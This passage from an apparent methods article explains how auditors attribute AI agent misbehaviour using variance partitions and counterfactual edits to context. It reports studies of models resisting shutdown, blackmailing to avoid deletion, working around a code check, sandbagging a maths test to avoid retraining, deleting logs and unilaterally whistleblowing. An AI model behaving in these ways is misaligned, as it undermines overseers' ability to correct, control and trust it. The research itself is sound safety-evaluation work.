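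When runs start from the same weights and the same text, the differences between them come from random sampling and are not evidence of a motive. Suppose an agent deletes the log in 30 of 100 such runs. Any inclination the model had at the start was present in all 100, so it can't explain why only those 30 ended in deletion. The reasoning in the 30 runs may well mention a motive, but the probability of writing that reasoning was also the same at the start of every run.

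For a yes-or-no action, the variance across runs gives no information beyond the action rate. If we score a run as 1 when the agent acts and 0 when it doesn't, an action rate of p gives a variance of p(1 − p). Rates of 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.16, although one agent acts four times as often as the other. The variance of spike counts is more informative because it can be larger or smaller than the mean would predict, and neuroscientists used this to detect changes in excitability.

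An auditor has to repeat the runs in each context to tell from the variance whether the action rate differs between contexts. Suppose an agent always deletes the log under half of the instructions and never under the other half. With one run per instruction, the outcomes have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. An agent that deletes the log half the time under every instruction produces the same mean and variance.

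Even with repeated runs, chance creates apparent differences between prompts. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, give a formula for this. If a researcher tries N system prompts and estimates the success rate of each from M runs, the expected variance of the estimates is:

(1 − 1/N) × average of p(1 − p)/M + variance of the true rates

If an agent has a true rate of 50% for some behaviour under each of 16 prompts, and each prompt is run ten times, the estimated rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. An auditor could easily see rates of 30% and 70% and conclude that the wording matters when it has no effect. Gao and colleagues ran 16 system prompts 128 times per question on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The true differences between system prompts were larger than the sampling noise on a test of following precise instructions, but smaller on competition mathematics.

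A variance partition also misses any tendency that is always active. If every model in a study deletes old logs in every run, whatever the instructions, then every outcome is 1 and there is no variance to divide among prompt, model and sampling. The tendency appears only in the average, μ, which the partition leaves out. Similarly, a study of a single model can't attribute any variance to the model, however unusual its behaviour, because there are no other models to compare it with. Studies therefore need to report the average rate alongside the shares.

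### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues asked twelve models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, a standard test of creativity. They wrote ten versions of the prompt and ran each one 100 times on each model, for a total of 12,000 responses. One version was a plain instruction. Five used well-known prompting strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The other four made minor changes to wording, format or order, or added spelling errors. An automatic scoring system rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. For each response, the researchers averaged these ratings and counted the ideas, a measure they call fluency.

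| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | about 11% (by subtraction) |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The two columns come from the same responses, so even within one experiment, the prompt's influence depends on what is measured. Originality varied about as much with the prompt as with the model, while fluency, the number of ideas, depended mainly on the model and on chance. None of the prompts asked for a particular number of ideas. If one had said "list exactly five", the prompt would probably have accounted for much more of the variation in fluency. The originality figure also depends on which prompts were used. The minor changes had little effect, and most of the gain in originality came from the persona, a prompt that suggested different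 domains and one that warned against generic ideas. If the prompts had been ten paraphrases of the plain instruction, they would have accounted for far less of the variation.

Some of the models' differences appeared only with certain prompts. The variance between models was 0.037 with the plain instruction and 0.112 with the creative persona. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the persona and as low as eleventh with other prompts, whereas Gemini 3 Pro came first or second with all of them. An auditor who tested only the plain instruction would have underestimated how much the models differ.

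Haase and colleagues report narrow margins of error, such as 35.82% to 37.14% for the prompt's share of the variation in originality. They calculated these margins by resampling runs within the same 120 combinations of model and prompt, so the margins don't cover other prompts or models. The effect attributed to the model also includes the effects of each provider's default settings and any hidden system prompt, and the variation between repeated runs may include changes on the provider's servers.

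The 10.56% for repeated runs is also a poor guide to how much chance matters in a single harmful action. Each originality score is an average over all the ideas in a response, from about 14 ideas for one model to more than 150 for others, and averaging reduces random variation. Whether an agent deletes a file is a single outcome, with no averaging to reduce the effect of chance.

### Rewording the same question

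Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, looked at changes that should make no difference. They took questions from well-known benchmarks and added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or paraphrases. In a check of 2,400 altered questions, a language model judged that 99.8% kept the information needed for the answer, and its judgements closely matched those of human experts on a smaller sample. The researchers then divided the variance in each model's correctness into parts. If D is the question, P the version of its wording and R the run, the full division is:

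Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|D]) + E[Var(E[Y|D,P] | D)] + E[Var(Y|D,P)]

The three terms are question difficulty, the effect of rewording the question, and the variation between identical runs. The design is nested because each question has its own set of rewordings. Rewording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than 25% in the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single type of alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

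But Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of rewording from chance. A model that gets a question right half the time under every wording would get some versions right and others wrong, and the analysis would attribute all of that variation to wording. They therefore describe the rewording share as an upper bound. Even a large share can be a small amount of variance when the total is low. The commercial models had less variance overall, and a model that answers 98% of questions correctly has a total variance of only about 0.02.

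Romanou and colleagues measured something different from the effect of the vague instruction in the log-file case. Replacing "clean up anything from the old runs" with "compress the outputs and keep all logs" changes the user's request, so a good agent should change its behaviour in response, but it should not do so in response to a typo. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore counts prompts as variants only if they keep the task, the content and the answer format the same. An auditor who groups both kinds of change under "prompt" gets a number that mixes sensitivity to meaning with sensitivity to noise.

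The noise can be large enough to hide differences between models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models. They measured how much each model's answers varied across random seeds and across 30 system prompts, which differed in tone and in how they described the imagined respondent. They then added the two standard deviations and divided by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs (42%). In those cases, a single answer is weak evidence of how a model's values differ from those of other models. Adding the standard deviations is deliberately cautious, and averaging over many prompts would reduce the noise. However, researchers often describe a model's values after asking each question only once.

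### Agents and the programs that run them

With agents, the harness is another source of variation. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed almost 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models (counting different reasoning settings as separate models) and 13 harnesses, which they call scaffolds. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks models. In slightly simplified notation, with t tasks and h harnesses, the reliability is:

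R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_E/(th))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT and V_MH are the variances from the model-task and model-harness interactions, and V_E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks reduces every error term except V_MH/h. If some models suit some harnesses better, we can't tell which model is better in general from a single harness, however many tasks we run. On one web-browsing benchmark, infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

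Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models, but from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking particular pairs of model and harness. Hardy and colleagues stress that these figures don't conflict. A bad match between model and harness is part of the answer for a company that wants to know whether its deployed agent is safe, but a source of error for a researcher studying the model's disposition. These runs measured success at tasks, so they don't show whether harmful behaviour depends on the harness as much.

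Hardy and colleagues worked in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose a clearer instruction reduces one model's action rate from 50% to 10%, and another's from 10% to 1.2%. The first model's rate fell by 40 percentage points and the second's by about 9, which is a strong interaction on that scale. But the odds fell to a ninth of their original value for both models, so there is no interaction in log-odds.

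Many agent tests can't separate the sources of variation because they change several things at once. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure computer networks, each trial uses a new version of the task as well as new random draws, and the analysis doesn't separate their effects. The measured variation also depends on which part of the behaviour researchers compare. For example, an agent might run a delete command every time but not always delete the same file. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports ten runs of each of 19 tasks. Agents were fairly consistent in the order in which they called tools (0.87 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less so in what they passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates (0.69).

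### Traits, states and error

Personality researchers face a similar problem. People differ from one another, but each person also behaves differently at work and at home. Latent state-trait theory describes an observed score as the sum of three parts:

score = trait + state + error

The trait is the person's stable level across situations, the state is the departure from that level in a particular situation, and the error comes from imperfect measurement. The trait's share of the variance is Var(trait) / [Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)].

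Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, applied this to 1,667 Reddit users, taking three posts by each user from three different forums. GPT-4o rated the posts on 26 psychological scales, using features that two other tools had extracted. With one tool, differences between people made up 26% of the variance and differences within the same person 74%. They concluded that context shapes how people express themselves two to three times as much as stable differences do.

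The 74% combines state and error, because the data contained no repeated measurements of the same person in the same situation. Harry and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the result, since the shares were nearly the same for all 26 scales and with both tools. But on individual scales, the two tools' scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. The researchers attribute this to differences in calibration, yet rescaling one set of scores leaves a correlation unchanged. A large part of the 74% may therefore be error. Harry and Feng (2026) later noted in *Personas Are Not People* that the figure still includes measurement noise.

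An auditor can measure how much of a language model's variation is chance better than a psychologist can for a person, because the auditor can run the model repeatedly from the same context. In this scheme, the trait corresponds to a model's average action rate across contexts, and the state corresponds to the change a particular context causes. Harry and Feng also separate the response to a situation that everyone shares from the response that is specific to a person. For example, if all models stop deleting logs when the instruction is clear, the response is shared. If one model deletes logs only when the instruction is vague and another hardly ever deletes them, the difference between them is specific to the situation.

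A disposition, as the term is used for agents, can include more than the trait. For example, a model that regularly deletes files when its instructions are vague, and never otherwise, has a stable tendency, but a variance partition will split that tendency between the model and the interaction of model and prompt.

### Two models, two kinds of instruction

In an invented example, model A deletes the log in 80% of runs when the instructions are ambiguous and model B in 20%. Neither deletes it when the instructions are clear.

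| | Ambiguous | Clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Suppose all four combinations are equally common. The overall rate is 0.25, so the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. It divides as follows:

- **Sampling.** With ambiguous instructions, the variance between runs is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for model A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for model B. With clear instructions it is zero. The average over the four combinations is 0.08, or 43% of the total.
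- **Instructions.** The averages for ambiguous and clear instructions are 0.5 and 0, each 0.25 away from the overall rate. The variance is 0.25² = 0.0625, or 33%.
- **Model.** The averages for A and B are 0.4 and 0.1, each 0.15 away from the overall rate. The variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, or 12%.
- **Interaction.** If the effects simply added up, model A would have a rate of 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.65 under ambiguous instructions. The true rate is 0.8, a difference of 0.15. The other three combinations are also off by 0.15 in one direction or the other, so the variance is again 0.0225, or 12%.

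If the company improves its instructions so that 90% of cases are clear, and the models don't change, the overall rate falls to 0.05 and the total variance falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

| Source | Half of cases clear | 90% of cases clear |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.0625 (33%) | 0.0225 (47%) |
| Model | 0.0225 (12%) | 0.0009 (2%) |
| Interaction | 0.0225 (12%) | 0.0081 (17%) |
| Sampling | 0.0800 (43%) | 0.0160 (34%) |
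| Total | 0.1875 | 0.0475 |

Although the model's share has dropped from 12% to about 2%, replacing A with B would still prevent three-quarters of A's deletions, reducing the deletion rate from 8% to 2%. When half the cases were clear, the same replacement would have reduced the rate from 40% to 10%, also by three-quarters. A manager who saw only the model's new share might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters which model the company uses.

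### Why a share of the variance is not a share of the cause

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments in a 1974 paper, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that goes with genetic differences. Researchers had argued from high heritability estimates that better schooling could do little to change IQ. Lewontin replied that a simple change in the environment can completely alter a trait, even one with a heritability of 100% in a given population.

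Lewontin argued that when causes work together, we cannot measure how much each one contributed. If two people each lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks each of them laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. According to Lewontin, analysing variation answers a different question, which is why members of a population differ from the average. The answer depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains, so the analysis is local to that population.

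In the two-model example, the model's share of the variance fell because the mix of instructions changed, and the instructions' share would likewise change with a different mix of models. Prompts may account for little of the variance because the model is insensitive to them, or because the researcher chose similar prompts.

Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If the company in the example made all of its instructions ambiguous, instructions would no longer contribute any variance, but the total would rise from 0.1875 to 0.25 because half of all runs would end in a deletion. The effect of standardising the instructions depends on which instruction the company chose as the standard, so the 33% share for instructions doesn't measure how much variance would disappear.

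Lewontin thought researchers should instead study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each genotype in each environment. For agents, this is the table of action rates for each model under each kind of instruction. Norms of reaction are very hard to measure in humans, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. They can be measured in fruit flies, where the genotype with the best survival at one temperature was not always the best at another. Language models are closer to the flies, since researchers can run the same weights in as many contexts as their budget allows.

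Lewontin allowed one exception, for cases where the effects of genes and environments add up. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the analysis can recover it from any mix, though the percentages would still depend on the mix. He warned that finding little interaction in a study doesn't show that the effects add up, since a narrow range of environments usually hides interaction. Action rates can't be additive over much of their range, because they must stay between 0 and 1. In the example, adding up the effects would give model B a rate of −0.15 under clear instructions.

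Another problem arises when one cause influences the other. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin colour and employers discriminate by it, so income would appear heritable in an analysis of variance. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, compares such cases to a plant whose genes affect the sandiness of the soil it grows in. Similarly, if a company's staff give the vaguest jobs to the model they trust most, that model can appear more prone to deletions in the company's records. Assigning instructions to models at random removes this problem at the start of a run, but the agent's own actions then affect what it reads.

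### What the shares are still good for

Lewontin concluded that the shares were useless and that researchers should stop looking for better ways to estimate them. Freese agreed with most of his argument but thought this went too far. A variance share is a fact about a particular population and can be useful when treated as one. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* makes a similar point with heart disease. Researchers can understand how cholesterol blocks arteries without knowing how large a risk it is in practice compared with, say, a lack of exercise. To find that out, they have to study how people differ.

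There is also some dispute about whether the shares carry any causal information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, methods for estimating heritability don't reveal the mechanisms by which traits develop. Egeland argues that a heritability above zero still makes it more likely that genetic differences contribute to differences in the trait. These claims can both be true. For an agent, a well-designed experiment shows more directly whether a factor contributes, because the researchers choose the prompt and the model. If the action rate differs reliably between prompts, the prompt affects it, but the experiment doesn't show how.

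The auditor therefore has to choose a population and state it. *Diversity and its causes* asks whether the standard should be a uniform distribution of genotypes and environments, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history has produced. An auditor's choice depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to find out what causes most of the variation in a company's deployment, the auditor should weight the contexts by how often they occur there, and 2% is then the correct figure for the model. The deployment mix is a poor guide to whether model A is safe to use elsewhere, because it contains so few of the contexts in which A misbehaves. The table of action rates serves both purposes, since readers can use it to recalculate the shares for a different mix, but they can't work out the rates from the shares.

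Researchers can also use the shares of variance to decide what to test next. When repeated runs account for most of the variance, they need more runs before comparing prompts. When the interaction is large, averages over models or prompts will mislead, and they should look at particular combinations. Gao and colleagues, for example, wanted to find better system prompts automatically, but averaging over 30 mathematics questions hid the differences between prompts, because different prompts worked better on different questions. They therefore picked the two questions on which success varied most between system prompts. Optimising a system prompt on those two questions also improved results on other reasoning tests and on a larger model, while optimising on all 30 had brought no improvement.

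## Editing the agent's inputs and running it again

An auditor investigating an incident usually starts with one context and one bad action, rather than the many contexts compared in a table of action rates. The auditor changes part of the context and runs the agent again to find out which parts mattered. This is the main tool of model forensics. Aditya and Gerson studied simulated cases of whistleblowing, deception, cheating and deliberate underperformance, and found this method by far the most effective way to test an explanation of a model's behaviour.

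### The procedure

In the log-file case, an investigation might go like this:

1. The auditor resamples from the original context to check that the deletion recurs and to measure its baseline rate.
2. The auditor reads the chain of thought in many of these runs, including some in which the agent left the log alone, and lists possible explanations. Perhaps the agent took the file for a leftover, or noticed that the disk was nearly full, or noticed that the file recorded its own commands.
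3. The auditor makes a counterfactual edit that should change the deletion rate under one explanation but not under the others. If the agent deletes the log because it records the agent's own commands, the rate should fall when the log records another program's commands instead.
4. The auditor resamples from the edited context and compares the two rates.
5. The auditor reads the new reasoning to check that the model interpreted the edit in the expected way.
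6. The auditor combines edits, because several explanations may be true at once.

A model's stated reasoning is a source of hypotheses about why it acted, but it can't confirm them, because the model may give a reason that had little effect on its action and leave out one that had a large effect.

The new runs should normally start right after the edit. If the auditor rewords the user's instruction but keeps the agent's later remark about "the old runs", the context contains reasoning about an instruction that no longer exists. (Researchers also edit the agent's reasoning on purpose, to test how much it affects later steps.)

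An edit reveals little if the baseline rate of the behaviour is close to zero. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models with pairs of conditions that differed in one respect. In one set of comparisons, 21 of 35 combinations of model and scenario had no violations with or without the edit, so those combinations couldn't show whether the edit mattered. Qi and colleagues also recommend a reference condition that tests whether the model can behave correctly. If an agent can't work out how to compress files, for example, deleting them isn't good evidence that it prefers deletion.

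### The funding email

Aditya and Gerson investigated Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in the most detail. They asked it to improve an email to investors that would go out automatically. A legal review among the company's documents revealed that its main customer was a security agency in Myanmar that used the product to track an ethnic minority. The model sometimes refused the task and sometimes polished the email without mentioning the surveillance. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email, which Aditya and Gerson counted as whistleblowing.

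As a control, Aditya and Gerson first replaced the surveillance content with mundane content. The whistleblowing rate fell to 0%, so the model wasn't adding warnings to every email. But the surveillance was unethical, possibly illegal and a risk to investors, and any of these might have prompted the warning, so they then tested narrower edits.

| Change to the context | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
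| None | 65% |
| Surveillance content replaced with mundane content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed, with vehicles tracked instead of people | 35% |
| Sentence about an automated, rarely checked workflow removed | 51% |
| Review changed to state that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Legal assessment added | 56% |
| Statement added that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Several major factors removed together | about 3% |

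Removing the ethical content reduced whistleblowing far more than any of the other narrower edits, but the rate was still 35%. Only a combination of edits brought the rate close to zero while leaving some of the troubling content in place. Aditya and Gerson concluded that ethical concern was the main motive and that several others contributed.

Removing the workflow sentence lowered the rate by 14 percentage points when the review described surveillance, but with mundane content the rate was zero with or without the sentence. Aditya and Gerson call the sentence an enabling factor, meaning that it affects whether the model acts on a concern but doesn't create the concern. In a variance partition, this effect is an interaction between the sentence and the review's content.

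### Why one edit at a time can mislead

Changing the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden seemed to make little difference. The effect became clear only after Aditya and Gerson removed several stronger factors, including a cue that the company was misrepresenting its business to investors.

| Other edits already in place | Myanmar | Sweden | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 59% | 6 points |
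| Several factors removed | 18% | 13% | 5 points |
| The same factors and the misrepresentation cue removed | 19% | 3% | 16 points |

In the last two rows, either the country or the misrepresentation cue was enough to sustain some whistleblowing. Removing the cue alone changed the rate from 18% to 19%, and changing the country alone lowered it to 13%. Doing both lowered it to 3%. An auditor who tested only the cue would have concluded that it had no effect, because the model could still respond to Myanmar.

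The effect attributed to each factor also depends on the order of the edits. If the auditor removes the cue first, the rate rises by 1 point, and changing the country then lowers it by 16. If the auditor changes the country first, the rate falls by 5 points, and removing the cue then lowers it by another 10. The total drop is 15 points in both cases.

The interaction also appears when the effect is measured in odds instead of percentages. Changing the country divides the odds of whistleblowing by about 1.3 in the first row, 1.5 in the second and 7.6 in the third.

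Small effects also require many runs. For two rates r₁ and r₂, each measured over n runs, the standard error of the difference is:

√( r₁(1 − r₁)/n + r₂(1 − r₂)/n )

With 100 runs per condition, the difference between 65% and 59% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a drop of 6 points could easily be due to chance. An auditor would need about 1,000 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, but only 40 for the drop from 65% to 35%. An auditor with a modest budget will therefore find the dominant causes and miss the weaker ones, even if no interactions hide them.

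### What the recipient changed

Aditya and Gerson kept the email's surveillance content the same and changed its recipient. Kimi K2.5's whistleblowing rate was 88% for the company's board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a potential buyer of the company, but only 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If the model had been acting only on an ethical objection to surveillance, the recipient shouldn't have mattered much.

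They inferred that the model was protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. The model told regulators and reporters about the surveillance less often than it told investors, even though regulators and reporters could do more about it. The inference is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes what belongs in the email. For example, a paragraph about surveillance would look odd in a message to a landlord, whatever the sender's motives.

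The model's explanations were a poor guide to how much each of its reasons mattered. When it had to justify each change to the email, it cited investor protection in 100% of whistleblowing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of removing the risk to investors. When Aditya and Gerson instead asked the model to rank its reasons, it usually put human rights first, which fits the results of the edits better.

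The justifications were more useful for checking whether an edit had worked. After the researchers removed the ethical content, mentions of human rights disappeared and mentions of ethics in general fell from 84% to 26%, so the edit had removed most of its target but not all of it.

Results from one scenario may not carry over to another. In two further scenarios, Aditya and Gerson added a general statement that the company's operations were lawful. The statement lowered whistleblowing by at most 9 points when the company helped clients find young adults to sell nicotine to, but by 29 points when the company tracked people whom a government planned to relocate. Aditya and Gerson couldn't fully explain the difference.

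### Predictions about amounts

An explanation can also predict how the action rate will change as the auditor gradually varies something. In an example from *Model Incrimination*, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a code library and then commit a small file (record it as a permanent change). The check looked for type errors, places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. The library already contained many of these, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or break its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would be.

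If the model was avoiding effort, the workaround rate should fall smoothly as the number of errors falls, and it did. The researchers also considered whether the model mistakenly thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors. If so, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

The smooth fall alone doesn't show that the model avoids effort, because a long task also gives it more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose that at each error the model has a fixed chance q of switching to a workaround, however much effort the fix would take. Over n errors, the chance of a workaround is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1%, the chance is about 13% for 140 errors and 2% for 20. An auditor could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of errors the same and making each one quicker to fix. The rate of workarounds should fall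 if the model is avoiding effort, but stay the same if each error carries a fixed risk.

The researchers then tested whether the model would hide a workaround by letting it choose between a narrow code review, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. The model was no more likely to choose the narrow review in runs where it had used a workaround than in runs without one. This is only weak evidence that it wasn't trying to hide the workaround, since it may have misunderstood the choice or suspected a test.

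### One instruction and a blackmail threat

In the blackmail scenario, a model learns that it faces deletion and can threaten someone to prevent it. Many people took the resulting blackmail as a sign of self-preservation. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) tested this interpretation on Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and consider what it meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

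The instruction never mentioned blackmail, so the input alone doesn't explain the 68-point drop. The model had to turn a request for reflection into a threat, and another model might have reflected and then accepted deletion. The edit shows that 86% was a poor estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone without encouragement. The remaining 18% is still a high rate for blackmail, and the edit doesn't explain it.

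### Changing many things at random

Testing every combination of edits soon becomes impractical, because twelve factors that can each be on or off have 4,096 combinations. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, therefore chose the settings at random. They studied 12 factors, including human oversight and explicit warnings against misaligned behaviour, in 11 simulated environments. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, an account of the work by Britain's AI Security Institute, the study covered 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. (CHIVE, an automated pipeline, also makes edits at scale, in order to test explanations of a model's behaviour.)

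In a random design, every run contributes to the estimate for every factor. A simple statistical model for the results is:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Here p is the action rate, a determines that rate when every factor is off, each x is 1 if a factor is on and 0 if it is off, and each b is that factor's effect. This version assumes that factors don't interact on the log-odds scale. Allowing for interactions between pairs of factors would add 66 terms, which is one reason such studies need so many runs.

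Järviniemi and colleagues classed six factors as strategic because they should matter to a model with goals of its own. These included a threat to the model's continued operation and a conflict between its goals and its operators'. They classed the other six, such as the date of the scenario, as non-strategic. Each group explained about half of the changes in behaviour, although the split varied between models. A goal conflict multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14% and a rate of 50% to 60%.

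The half-and-half split depends on the choice of factors, as UK AISI acknowledges. The effects of individual factors are more informative. UK AISI suggests that if a clarification stops the behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation, whereas if the behaviour increases under goal conflict, that points towards misalignment. Neither inference is certain. A goal conflict might, for instance, only draw the model's attention to an opportunity to delete messages.

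The averages also cover many environments, so they are more useful for describing models than for explaining one incident. An auditor could apply the same random design to a single transcript.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The most contested use of edits concerns Palisade Research's shutdown experiments. Palisade asked models to solve a series of simple maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the machine down. A model could comply by running the command, or it could disable or rewrite the script and carry on with the maths.

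Schlatter and colleagues varied the instructions and where they appeared. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the main results. The three most capable of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A user message telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the message added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only after Palisade stated that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

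In Google DeepMind's experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model complied at once in 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown. Adding an advance instruction raised this to 84%, and stating that shutdown took priority raised it to 100%. The researchers then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer one, and it still complied in all 1,000 runs. The same clarified instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

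The edit that produced full compliance stated a priority and also told the model to comply by continuing to call the command. Gemini had sometimes failed to do this because it interpreted accepting shutdown as doing nothing further. Correcting that misinterpretation may account for some of the improvement from 84% to 100%.

The wording also helps explain why Palisade still found some resistance after clarifying its instructions. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, the prompts were less effective at preventing resistance than their own. A small replication published by BlueDot, which organises short AI safety projects, found a similar difference. In Palisade's environment, with its instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had measured for the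 same model and condition. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's results that AI systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The experiment involved no serious harm, it was a single study of a single task, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the behaviour in Google DeepMind's version. The third reason is the weakest, because Grok 4 stood out only when the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs. When it was in the system prompt instead, o4-mini still resisted fairly often.

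### Does an instruction remove a tendency or override it?

A small calculation shows how a clear instruction could hide a tendency without removing it, as critics of Google DeepMind's conclusion suggested. Suppose the log-odds of resisting shutdown start at zero, rise by 2 if the model prefers to stay on, and fall by 10 if the instructions put shutdown first.

| | No preference for staying on | Preference for staying on |
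|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | 50% | 88% |
| Shutdown has clear priority | 0.005% | 0.03% |

The preference makes a large difference when instructions are unclear. When they are clear, a model with the preference would still have about a 71% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs, so results from the clarified condition can't show whether the preference exists. They do limit how strong it could be, since any such preference was too weak to overcome the instruction in these experiments.

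Google DeepMind's control experiment addresses the objection more directly. The researchers reused the original instructions but asked the model to shut down only after it had submitted its answers. Shutdown could no longer stop the model from finishing the task, and all three models complied every time. A strong desire to keep running would have led to resistance there too, although a model with a mild one could still have complied with a direct request.

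The participants in the debate also disagreed about why the answer matters. One critic argued that a model can be dangerous without a lasting wish to survive, because it will resist shutdown across many tasks if it works out in each new session that staying on would help with the current task. The other side replied that a goal set by the prompt is easier to control, because the prompt can also contain a rule that overrides it. The disagreement depends on whether a few general rules can cover situations that nobody foresaw, and an edit that mentions shutdown explicitly can't test that.

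Another commenter on Palisade's results proposed that models trained on automatically graded tasks behave as if an unseen grader were always scoring them. The commenter wrote prompts that, in effect, awarded points for shutting down once the warning arrived. Also telling the models that they would never run again didn't appreciably increase their resistance to shutdown. This result fits a strong habit of task completion better than a general survival instinct, though the commenter had adjusted the prompts' wording using two of the tested models.

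### Experiments that would separate the two readings

In Palisade's design, shutdown ends both the model's run and its task, so resistance could protect either. A better experiment would vary the two independently.

| | The task still gets done | The task is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps running | Neither explanation predicts resistance | Task completion predicts resistance |
| The model shuts down | Self-preservation predicts resistance | Both predict resistance |

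Palisade's experiment belongs in the bottom right cell, and Google DeepMind's control belongs in the bottom left. The full compliance in the control supports task completion as the explanation. Researchers could fill the top right cell by warning the model that the next command will cancel the remaining problems but leave the machine on. They could create another version of the bottom left cell by shutting the model down partway through and promising that a second model will finish the problems.

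The instructions should be ambiguous enough to produce resistance in about half of the runs in the bottom right cell. Otherwise all four rates could be close to zero, as in the calculation above. Researchers could also vary how permanent the shutdown is, from a brief pause to deletion, while keeping the harm to the task the same. If resistance increased with permanence, that would be evidence of a preference for staying on.

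These experiments can't show how well an instruction generalises. To test this, researchers would have to keep Google DeepMind's clarified wording and change the situation. BlueDot's replication suggests raising the pressure to finish the task, making the shutdown look like a system fault, or having a user encourage the model to save its work. If the model resisted shutdown again, the clarification would have suppressed resistance only in the original setting. A participant in the debate suggested another test, giving the model a goal through training instead of the prompt and seeing whether it resists shutdown without conflicting instructions.

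Clarification doesn't always work in the original setting, either. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model sometimes continued to attack a person it described as simulated, even after the context had made clear that the person was real.

### When an edit does something else

An edit can fail to make the change the auditor intended. In one of Aditya and Gerson's tests, DeepSeek R1 read a document stating that further training would remove its abilities if it scored above 50% on a maths test. It deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the user wanted a low score, so Aditya and Gerson added a sentence explaining that the goal was to measure its maximum ability. The rate fell only to 34.9%.

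In the new reasoning, the model often acknowledged the sentence but treated the document as the more important instruction. When the researchers presented the document in ways that made clear it was not a request to underperform, the rate fell to 4.2%. The first edit had been too weak to test the explanation, and an auditor who stopped there might have blamed self-preservation for the remaining cases.

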